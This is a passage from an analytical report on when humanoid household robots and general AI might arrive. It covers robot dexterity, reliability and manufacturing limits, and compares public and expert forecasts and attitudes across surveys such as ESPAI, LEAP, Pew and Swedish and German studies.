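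Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, gives a similar date. He thinks a general-purpose household humanoid needs about another decade of progress in both hardware and AI, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post describes Jonas as a habitual optimist and says that even he expects less progress than LEAP's slow AI progress scenario assumes. If so, LEAP's respondents may have been choosing among scenarios that were all on the fast side, which matters when comparing the robotics forecasts with others.

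Bank of America's analysts forecast how many humanoids will ship, rather than what the robots will be able to do. They expect shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030, Fortune (2026) reports. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter of 2026 to reach 90,000, more than three times as many as in the previous quarter. By the Chinese industry count, they might reach it. Banks earn fees when companies raise money and when clients trade shares, so forecasts of a large market suit them, though an analyst who keeps pushing back predicted dates also loses credibility.

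The public's median of 2032 is later than several company leaders expect a breakthrough, but earlier than Jonas and Digitimes think a robot could do general housework at all, let alone be common. Americans therefore seem more hopeful than the analysts about robots at home, unless many respondents were thinking of robot vacuum cleaners.

### Can robots learn to use their hands?

Much of the disagreement over dates concerns whether robots can learn manual skills the way chatbots learned to write. Developers trained chatbots on an enormous amount of text that people had already produced for other reasons. Nobody has recorded data about touch, such as how hard fingers press on a wet glass, on anything like that scale.

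The sceptics' first concern is touch. A person can find a key in a coat pocket without looking, but a robot that relies on cameras loses sight of an object just as its fingers close around it. Cosima du Pasquier, the founder of Haptica Robotics, told the Humanoids Summit that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb" (Fortune, 2025). Her company works on giving robots a sense of touch, so she has an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but the experimental results also suggest that the problem is serious.

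Physical Intelligence, a company that develops learned control software, had a robot unlock a lockbox and a door with a key. The robot took about five times as long as a person. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Epoch AI that the company had trained it on those locks. The company's robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time across a set of difficult household challenges that included the key task.

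Optimists can answer that the robots managed these tasks with only simple grippers. Denain and Rivière think software has often made up for crude hardware in robotics, and cite Physical Intelligence as an example. Better hands are also coming. AgiLink, a spin-off of AgiBot, says its newest hand can sense touch over its entire surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Brooks's claim is about today's humanoids, so a robot with such a hand could become dexterous without proving him wrong. But someone still has to collect pressure data for training, because videos of people working don't record it.

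Shao Hao expected to wait a decade, mainly because robots need large amounts of cheap data from real tasks, and that data is scarce. Wang Xiaogang agreed that companies must collect far more data, but thought they could speed this up with simulation and "world models", programs that predict how surroundings will change when a robot acts. Their predictions differ by eight years mainly because they disagree about how well artificial data can replace real data.

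Some evidence supports the optimists. Most leading companies now use foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with models each trained for a single task, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying model on data from about 104 homes, and it performed nearly as well in new homes as a version trained on data from those homes. The company has also shown a model folding 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in an unfamiliar house.

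These results matter because of transfer, a robot's ability to apply what it has learned to new objects, rooms and tasks. Epoch AI considers it the main obstacle between demonstrations and everyday use. A factory can keep its parts and lighting the same for years, but a home keeps changing, as when a family buys new pans or leaves the dishwasher half full. Companies have barely tested transfer for most household tasks. Even the best models still need extra training on each difficult task, and adapting to a new kitchen may be easier for them than handling dried food on an unfamiliar dish.

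GPT-6 Astra helps robots plan tasks. A general model can work out that a mug belongs in the cupboard and keep track of where the cupboard is, and the Stanford trial suggests that it can now do this in an unfamiliar room. This does not show that the model can control how tightly a robot grips the mug. Wang Xingxing's new forecast depends on progress in general models carrying over to physical skill, which one trial in one kitchen cannot establish. More convincing evidence would be a robot that did a fixed list of chores in several dozen homes that its maker had not chosen, with every failure recorded.

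### Reliability and safety

Even a dexterous robot is not very useful if someone has to watch it. Alberto Rodriguez, who leads work on the behaviour of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, calls reliability the biggest problem holding robotics companies back, according to Telegraf.news' *Заменят ли роботы-гуманоиды людей на заводах в 2026 году?* (2025).

The difficulty grows with the length of the job. Suppose cleaning a kitchen takes 20 separate steps and one failure spoils the job. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time would finish about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95 percent, the rate Physical Intelligence reports for T-shirts, it would finish only 36 percent of the time. Real robots do somewhat better because they can detect a mistake and try again, as Figure's humanoid did when sorting packages. But a robot cannot undo dropping a glass or burning an onion, which is one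 reason cooking is among the hardest household tasks on Epoch AI's list.

Wang Xingxing's test looks lenient. A robot could pass it with only 64 successes in 100 attempts, by failing every task in one home out of five and a fifth of the tasks in the others. Such a robot would be a scientific breakthrough, but it would frustrate its owner. Epoch AI guesses that a robot would have a large consumer market at around $20,000 if it could do the laundry and cleaning with more than 90 percent reliability. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots already in commercial use are over 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent.

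Robots can be useful even if they are slow. They typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task, but they can work for most of the day, and few owners will mind if a robot takes an hour to do the towels while they are out.

Safety is harder to compromise on. Christian Hubicki, a roboticist whom Telegraf.news also quotes, calls it one of the hardest problems in robotics. Engineers can make an industrial arm stop when a person comes too close, but a two-legged robot must keep moving its joints to stay upright, and cutting its power may make it fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. The usual solution is to keep people away from the robot. Amazon's Vulcan works in an area without humans, and Digitimes expects factory humanoids to start the same way. That isn't possible in a home, so robots could work well in factories for years without showing that they are safe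 to have around a family.

### Why capable robots would still be scarce

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière examined how quickly factories could supply humanoids if the optimists are right and the robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027. Manufacturers have to build each robot from parts, whereas software companies can copy a better program almost at once.

Production of humanoids doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. If that continued, annual production would reach roughly 75 million by 2031. Denain and Rivière do not trust this extrapolation because the trend starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Companies that buy a few humanoids for marketing are unlikely to order thousands more.

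The tightest limit they found is the supply of precision reducers. These are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Their reference design for a humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four of the cycloidal type. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary kind and 2 million of the cycloidal kind a year, and both totals give the same ceiling:

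3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

The real ceiling is lower because other machines need reducers too, and hands with many motors would lower it further. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030 would therefore require more reducers than the world makes now, but no more than suppliers already seem likely to make by then.

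Building factories also takes time. With unlimited money, a company could build one in six to nine months in China, but it would usually need two years or more in the West, or six to ten months if it converted an existing car plant. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers.

The table shows Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many humanoids the world could be making per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

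| Humanoids per year | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer supply grows aggressively and new factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

Denain and Rivière also compared the task with past emergencies, including American tank production in the Second World War and drone production during the war in Ukraine. This gave a higher range of 10 to 30 million. They prefer the lower figures because much of 2028 would go into building capacity. Both ranges depend on a leap in ability that may not come by 2027, so neither is a prediction.

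Ten million robots a year is still few compared with the number of people who might want one. Supplying the United States' 130 million or so households would take 13 years, even if every robot went to an American home and none to a factory. Someone who expects capable humanoids in 2028 could therefore reasonably expect most homes to be without one in 2040.

Humanoids would at first be too expensive for many of those homes. The parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects this to fall below $17,000 by 2030. Unitree already sells a simpler model, the G1, for $13,500, but even that is far more than most people in Altman Solon's survey would pay. Businesses that can offset the cost with savings on wages would probably outbid households for years.

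Robots that build other robots could shorten all these delays. Denain and Rivière leave this out of their estimates, along with the possibility that a far more capable AI would manage the expansion. They expect robot-built robots to matter only after the first few waves of production, because the robots that would staff the new factories have to be built first.

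## Does the public expect general AI sooner or later than experts do?

In surveys from 2017 and 2018, the public expected general AI much sooner than AI researchers did. In most surveys since 2025, experts have expected faster progress than the public has. The evidence is better than for humanoid robots, because several research groups have asked respondents to give years and probabilities, and two of them asked the public and experts identical questions. But each survey of the public defined general AI differently, and changing the definition can shift AI researchers' estimates by more than half a century.

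### Readers and researchers in 2017

In early 2017, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, asked specialists and laypeople when a computer might be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the respondents were 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 roboticists, and 548 readers of an article about AI on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

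Readers expected general AI sooner than the experts did. The median reader gave it a 50 percent chance by 2039, compared with 2061 for the median AI researcher and 2065 for the median roboticist. Readers put a 90 percent chance at 2060, while neither group of experts reached 90 percent until after 2100.

These years are approximate, because respondents chose from eight options (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never") and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between neighbouring options. The researchers' median of 2061 therefore represents a point somewhere between 2050 and 2075, while the readers' median fell between 2030 and 2040. The gap could be a good deal smaller or larger than 22 years, but rounding cannot explain all of it.

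The answers to Walsh's other questions support the finding. He listed 70 occupations and asked which were at risk of automation within two decades. The readers picked 36.5 on average, the AI researchers 31.1 and the roboticists 29.0. The groups differed most over professional work. A third of the readers thought electrical engineers were at risk, compared with 6 percent of the specialists. For economists, it was 39 percent of the readers and 12 percent of the specialists. People who expected general AI early also tended to pick more occupations, so the readers' early dates seem to reflect a consistent belief that machines were catching up quickly.

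However, the readers did not represent the general public well. They had chosen to read an article about AI, 85 percent had a degree, 40 percent reported an income above $100,000, and more than a third lived in Australia. Walsh assumed that most were not AI experts, but he does not seem to have asked.

### American adults in 2018

A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans produced an even earlier date. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), who published the results in 2019, asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Zhang and Dafoe also combined all the answers using the method of ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey of researchers. By that method, the public saw a 50 percent chance by 2026,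 compared with 2061 for the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI.

That is a gap of 35 years, but the two groups were asked about different machines. The Americans' question was about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. ESPAI's HLMI must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so it should come later.

GovAI doubted that the definitions explained the difference, partly because 35 years seemed too large a gap. This argument is weaker now, because ESPAI's respondents have repeatedly put two nearly identical milestones more than 50 years apart. GovAI also cited its pilot survey of July 2017, in which Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave a median 44 percent chance by 2027 and 62 percent by 2037. GovAI described the pilot as using ESPAI's definition. But the question it quotes is about systems with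 "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much easier standard to meet than ESPAI's, so the pilot does not show whether the definitions explain the difference.

The main survey offers better evidence, because its 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering answered the same question, with the same definition, as everyone else. They expected general AI slightly later than other respondents did, giving it a median probability of 50 percent by 2028 and 73 percent by 2068. Still, their answers were much closer to those of other Americans than to those of AI researchers.

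The way GovAI asked its question probably affected the answers too. People who have no idea how likely something is often say 50 percent. If many respondents did so for the ten-year question, the shortest period on offer, their answers would have produced a date around 2028 even though they had no real view on timing. Among researchers, however, asking about fixed years has produced later dates. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability of HLMI by certain years and the other half for the years at which it would reach certain probabilities. The first group put a 50 percent chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. If laypeople respond in the same way, GovAI's wording made the American public seem to expect HLMI later than it really did.

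The size of the gap also depends on which experts are compared with the public. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list last updated in 2024, covers 20 surveys going back to 1972. In those before 2016, the median dates for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. Several of these surveys questioned people at conferences on general AI, who may have joined the field because they thought success was near. Walsh's readers gave 2039, close to the 2040 given by people at two such conferences, so they were early only compared with mainstream AI researchers. The American public's date of 2026 was earlier than any 50 percent date on the list. In 2019 GovAI also surveyed 296 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, whose median was 2059.

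### AI researchers bring their dates forward

Since then, AI researchers have moved much closer to the dates that laypeople once gave. ESPAI has always used the same definition of HLMI, so its rounds are easier to compare with one another than with other surveys. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It dropped to 2047 in October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Using the answers of respondents who had been given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the drop since 2022 was very unlikely to be due to chance.

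AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast date for HLMI in that round had moved to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 18.

The experts' date for full automation of labor has also moved, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round. A comparison with the public can therefore use either 2042 or 2098 as the experts' answer, and that choice largely determines which group looks more hopeful.

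The latest ESPAI received 2,052 answers to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10 percent, down from 15 percent in 2023. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it uses to find participants. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, 2042 is too late as an estimate for the whole field. The estimate also reflects what researchers thought in 2024, before they had seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

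Respondents to a small poll in October 2026 gave much earlier dates. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought general AI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. In total, 66 percent thought it had already arrived or would by 2031. But the poll's definition required only a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, so a respondent could believe that today's chatbots qualify and still expect HLMI to be decades away. The result is a reason to treat 2042 as dated, but the sample is too small and the definition too loose to support a new date.

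### Most Swedes answer "never"

The best sample of the public comes from Sweden. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey and received 1,026 completed questionnaires between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen. The table shows the answers of the 938 people who said no or gave a period.

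| When AI will do all jobs as well as humans | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.7% |
| 1–5 years | 4.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% |
| Never | 71.6% |

Only 28.4 percent of Swedes expect general AI, so the median Swede gives no date. Among those who do expect it, nearly half chose ten years or less, about one in five chose "more than 20 years", and the median date is around 2035. The abstract by Fors Connolly and colleagues is therefore misleading when it says that respondents projected general AI beyond 20 years. Swedes disagree mainly about whether AI will ever do every job.

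The Swedish question was about jobs, as Fors Connolly and colleagues point out, so the 71.6 percent who said "never" are better compared with researchers' forecasts for full automation of labor than with their 2042 date. Researchers in the 2023 ESPAI gave full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. In Sweden, 13 percent of respondents expected machines to do all jobs by about 2034. A share of people is not an average probability, but the 13 and 10 percent figures do not suggest that Swedes expect full automation later than researchers do. A researcher who thinks it is a century away might also tick "will not" on a questionnaire that offers only yes and no.

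Many respondents seem to have taken the mention of jobs and robots literally. More people expected AI to produce superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9 percent) than expected it to match humans at every job, even though a superintelligent machine should be able to learn any trade. Someone might fear a computer program that outwits governments and still doubt that a machine will ever cut hair or repair a roof as well as a person.

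Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Even so, because the sample was random, this survey represents its country's population more reliably than GovAI's or Walsh's survey represents any group.

### One panel, three groups

LEAP is the most useful source for a direct comparison, because experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years, with new questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

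Not everyone answers every wave. The second wave had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population, but most of the group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research and may think about AI more than the general public does.

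In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71 percent of comparisons, more progress in 21 percent, and no significant difference in 9 percent. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent. The experts' median forecast for the share of US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles was 20 percent, and the public's was 12 percent. Nearly a quarter of the experts, but only 6 percent of the public, expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by then.

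These questions ask how far AI will have come by a given year, rather than when it will reach a given level. The answers still suggest a timing gap, because if AI's share of working hours keeps rising, someone who expects 10 percent in 2030 must expect 18 percent later than someone who expects 18 percent in 2030. But the two groups' expectations overlap. When the institute compared randomly chosen pairs of an expert and a member of the public, the expert was only 16 percent more likely than chance to be the one who expected faster progress.

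In those early waves, the average expert thought that 23 percent of the panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030, according to the corrected version of *Introducing LEAP*. This result is widely repeated as a 23 percent "chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it is not a probability of that event.

The public sometimes expects AI milestones sooner than experts do. In LEAP's fourth wave, respondents forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median member of the public gives a 50 percent chance of this by the end of 2031, a year before the experts and two years before the superforecasters. The difference is small, and the answer depends on investors' enthusiasm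 as well as on what AI can do. Still, the result suggests that the public is not simply adding a few years to every forecast.

### Eight hours of programming

The clearest timing gap comes from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems by timing how long skilled people take to complete software tasks and then finding the task length at which an AI model succeeds at a given rate. Respondents forecast when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

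All three groups had nearly the same expectations for the end of 2026. The best model could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for December was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The forecasts diverge only after that, on how long models will take to reach 8-hour tasks. The public expected the horizon to double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, but then to take about eleven years to reach 8 hours, which is about 1.4 further doublings (log₂(8/3)). The experts expected the remaining 1.2 doublings to take about four years, and the superforecasters about two.

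Every group's median forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026, and the public's imply that it will almost stop. Each median comes from a separate question, so possibly no individual expected this. Many members of the public may also have based their 2026 answers on the baseline that LEAP gave them, and their answers about eight hours on a general sense that such advances take a long time.

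In another change since the first waves, the superforecasters expected more progress than the experts on this question, which puts them furthest from the public. Where the two groups differed in 2025, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

### LEAP's date for general AI

In the same wave, the experts gave general AI itself an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, with a median year of 2050 if it arrives. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a slightly earlier year, 2047. The experts were very uncertain about the date. If general AI arrives at all, they gave a 25 percent chance that it will do so by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

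Removing the condition makes the experts' date later. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' 50 and 75 percent years, in the late 2050s. LEAP's experts therefore expect general AI later than the researchers in the latest ESPAI expected HLMI, even though LEAP's system need not do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. Perhaps economists and policy specialists are more cautious than AI researchers, or perhaps LEAP's respondents allowed time for the system to go on sale and for most of the panel to accept that it had arrived. The definition may also have been somewhat unclear, since the institute's summary sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional but a footnote describes it as "the top human performance".

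The Forecasting Research Institute gives no public date for general AI in that summary, and the date can't be worked out from the public's answer on programming. A system that outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation would have to handle a day's programming, so someone who expects the programming in 2037 should not expect general AI any earlier. But the median American could expect general AI in 2042, for example, which would be consistent with a slow forecast for programming and still earlier than the experts' date of 2050.

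### How important AI will be by 2040

LEAP also asked all three groups how much AI will matter by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10.

In spring 2026, the experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 8, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. That adds up to a 70 percent chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same, at 34, 23 and 8.5 percent, while the public expected less.

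The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

This is the best evidence of a change over time in both groups, because the wording and many of the respondents stayed the same. But it is only indirect evidence of when people expect general AI to arrive. Someone could expect it by 2035 and still give it a modest score for 2040 because they think governments and firms will take decades to make use of it.

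### The heads of AI companies

People who run AI companies have given earlier dates than any of these expert groups. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought general AI could come as early as 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI saw systems that "start to point to AGI" coming into view. Two months earlier, Altman had said it would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, suggesting in August 2025 that it would take five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly closer to five.

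LEAP's median expert thinks such dates are possible but unlikely. The forecasts give an 80 percent chance that general AI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. Together, these imply only a 20 percent chance by 2039, and all three men named years before then. But they were not using LEAP's definition, and "could come as early as" describes the early end of a range, which isn't comparable with a median.

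The optimism of AI company leaders does not seem typical of the industry. In LEAP's early waves, the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists differed about as often as expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 people from industry worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which may be too few to reveal a distinct view inside those companies. According to Fortune, many researchers regard the leaders' claims as marketing. However, Todd (2026) judges in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

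### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main results in date order. Unless otherwise noted, each year is the one by which the group gave general AI a 50 percent chance of arriving.

| Survey | Milestone | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 to 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Not asked | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) | Not asked |
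| Walsh, 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2039 (548 readers) | 2061 (200 AI researchers), 2065 (101 roboticists) | Not asked |
| GovAI, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | 2026 (2,000 Americans) | Not asked | Not asked |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | All jobs, as well as humans | 71.6% "never"; about 2035 among the rest (1,026 Swedes) | Not asked | Not asked |
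| Company leaders, 2025 | General AI, by their own definitions | Not asked | Individual statements from "as early as 2026" to 2035 | Not asked |
| LEAP, Wave 4 | Three $10 billion companies with at most five employees each | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| LEAP, Wave 8, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| LEAP, Wave 8, 2026 | General AI, non-physical work only, if it arrives before 2100 | No date in the summary | 2050 | 2047 |
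| LEAP, Wave 8, 2026 | Average expected importance of AI by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |

In older surveys, the public expected general AI two or three decades sooner than experts did, but in the newest surveys the public expects slower progress than experts do on most questions. This reversal is probably real, because LEAP found it across dozens of forecasts using identical wording for both groups. The evidence is much stronger for particular abilities and uses of AI than for general AI as a whole. The only recent public estimate of when general AI will arrive comes from Sweden, and it is consistent with the public expecting it either sooner or later than experts do.

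The surveys that included the public each asked a different question, so the differences between their results don't measure how far public opinion has moved. The researchers' change of mind alone can't explain the reversal, because their most recent estimate, 2042, is still three years later than the date Walsh's readers gave in 2017.

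## Do the public and experts also disagree about benefits and harms?

Experts are more hopeful than the public about what AI will do, by about 15 to 50 percentage points depending on the survey and the question. This disagreement is separate from the one about when the technology will arrive. On some questions, the public thinks a development is more likely than experts do but likes it less. The main comparisons covered AI in general, so they offer little direct evidence on humanoid robots.

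### Pew's paired surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October. The Pew Research Center recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses and weighted their answers to match the population.

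Pew could not do the same for experts, because nobody has a reliable count of them. Instead, it listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and invited those living in the United States. Each had to confirm that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy, social science or ethics, so the group is broader than the AI researchers in ESPAI. Pew left the experts' answers unweighted and says they represent only the people who replied.

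| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 15% | 43% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
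| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

The other 83 percent of the public includes people who answered "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", as well as those who expected harm to the country. On the personal question, a third of the public was unsure. The public and the experts could both be right about their own lives, since the same technology might help a researcher's career and eliminate a cashier's job.

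Experts worry about false information and bias as much as the public does, and only about one in ten people in each group expects AI to be good for elections. Both groups also worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much. They differ most on work and personal benefit.

Experts' views also differed by sex. Among experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women among the public. The overall expert figure of 56 percent implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. An evenly split sample with the same views would have given about 50 percent, so the sex ratio explains only a small part of the gap with the public. Even the women experts were more hopeful than men in the general population.

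### Faster progress, fewer lost jobs

The public and experts disagree about harm for reasons beyond how fast they expect AI to advance. Experts usually expect faster progress, but 39 percent of Pew's experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years, compared with 64 percent of the public.

Answers about particular occupations were more mixed. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. The public was more likely than experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. But 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. Experts in LEAP also expected driverless cars to spread faster than the public did, so in this case expecting faster progress does seem to go with expecting more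 job losses.

### The American public since 2021

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023 and have stayed that way. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023, ChatGPT's first year. It has been between 50 and 52 percent since, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 9 percent in June 2026. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small movements since 2023 may be due to chance.

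Young adults are the exception to this levelling off. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55 percent of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group has been. Young adults are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026).

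More people are using AI, but this has not made the public as a whole more enthusiastic. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. More adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on society and on themselves.

In 2024, Americans were relatively optimistic about AI in medicine. That August, 44 percent expected it to have a positive effect on medical care and 19 percent a negative one, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that by June 2026, the public was split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' health, and 60 percent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.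 These results may not show a decline in optimism, because the questions differ and a person can expect AI to improve medicine over 20 years but still not want it involved in their own diagnosis now.

### Germans and academics on 71 scenarios

The German study *Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2026) separates likelihood from value more directly. It compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. The detailed results below come from the 2024 preprint, *Misalignments in AI Perception*, whose tables count 1,100 members of the public. Each participant rated 15 statements, randomly selected from 71, about what AI will do in ten years. They judged how likely each statement was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true.

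The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so the averages are not percentages or probabilities. On average, experts rated the statements as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). Both groups' average ratings for value were negative, at −4 for experts and −20 for the public. These averages depend on how many alarming statements the researchers included, so the differences between the groups are more informative.

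None of the statements mentions a robot. The first three in the table come closest to describing one, although a conversation partner for old people would not need a body.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | 50 | 4 |
| takes off, flies and lands aircraft | 45 | 25 | 44 | −7 |
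| is a conversation partner in elderly care | 65 | 34 | 30 | 18 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | −4 | −22 |
| is beyond human control | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 3 | −34 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

Both groups thought self-driving cars were likely, but experts liked the idea far more. Compared with experts, the public gave AI a higher chance of being more intelligent than humans in ten years and viewed that prospect more negatively. Only about 25 experts on average rated each statement (119 × 15 ÷ 71), so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance, though the 46-point difference over the value of self-driving cars probably isn't.

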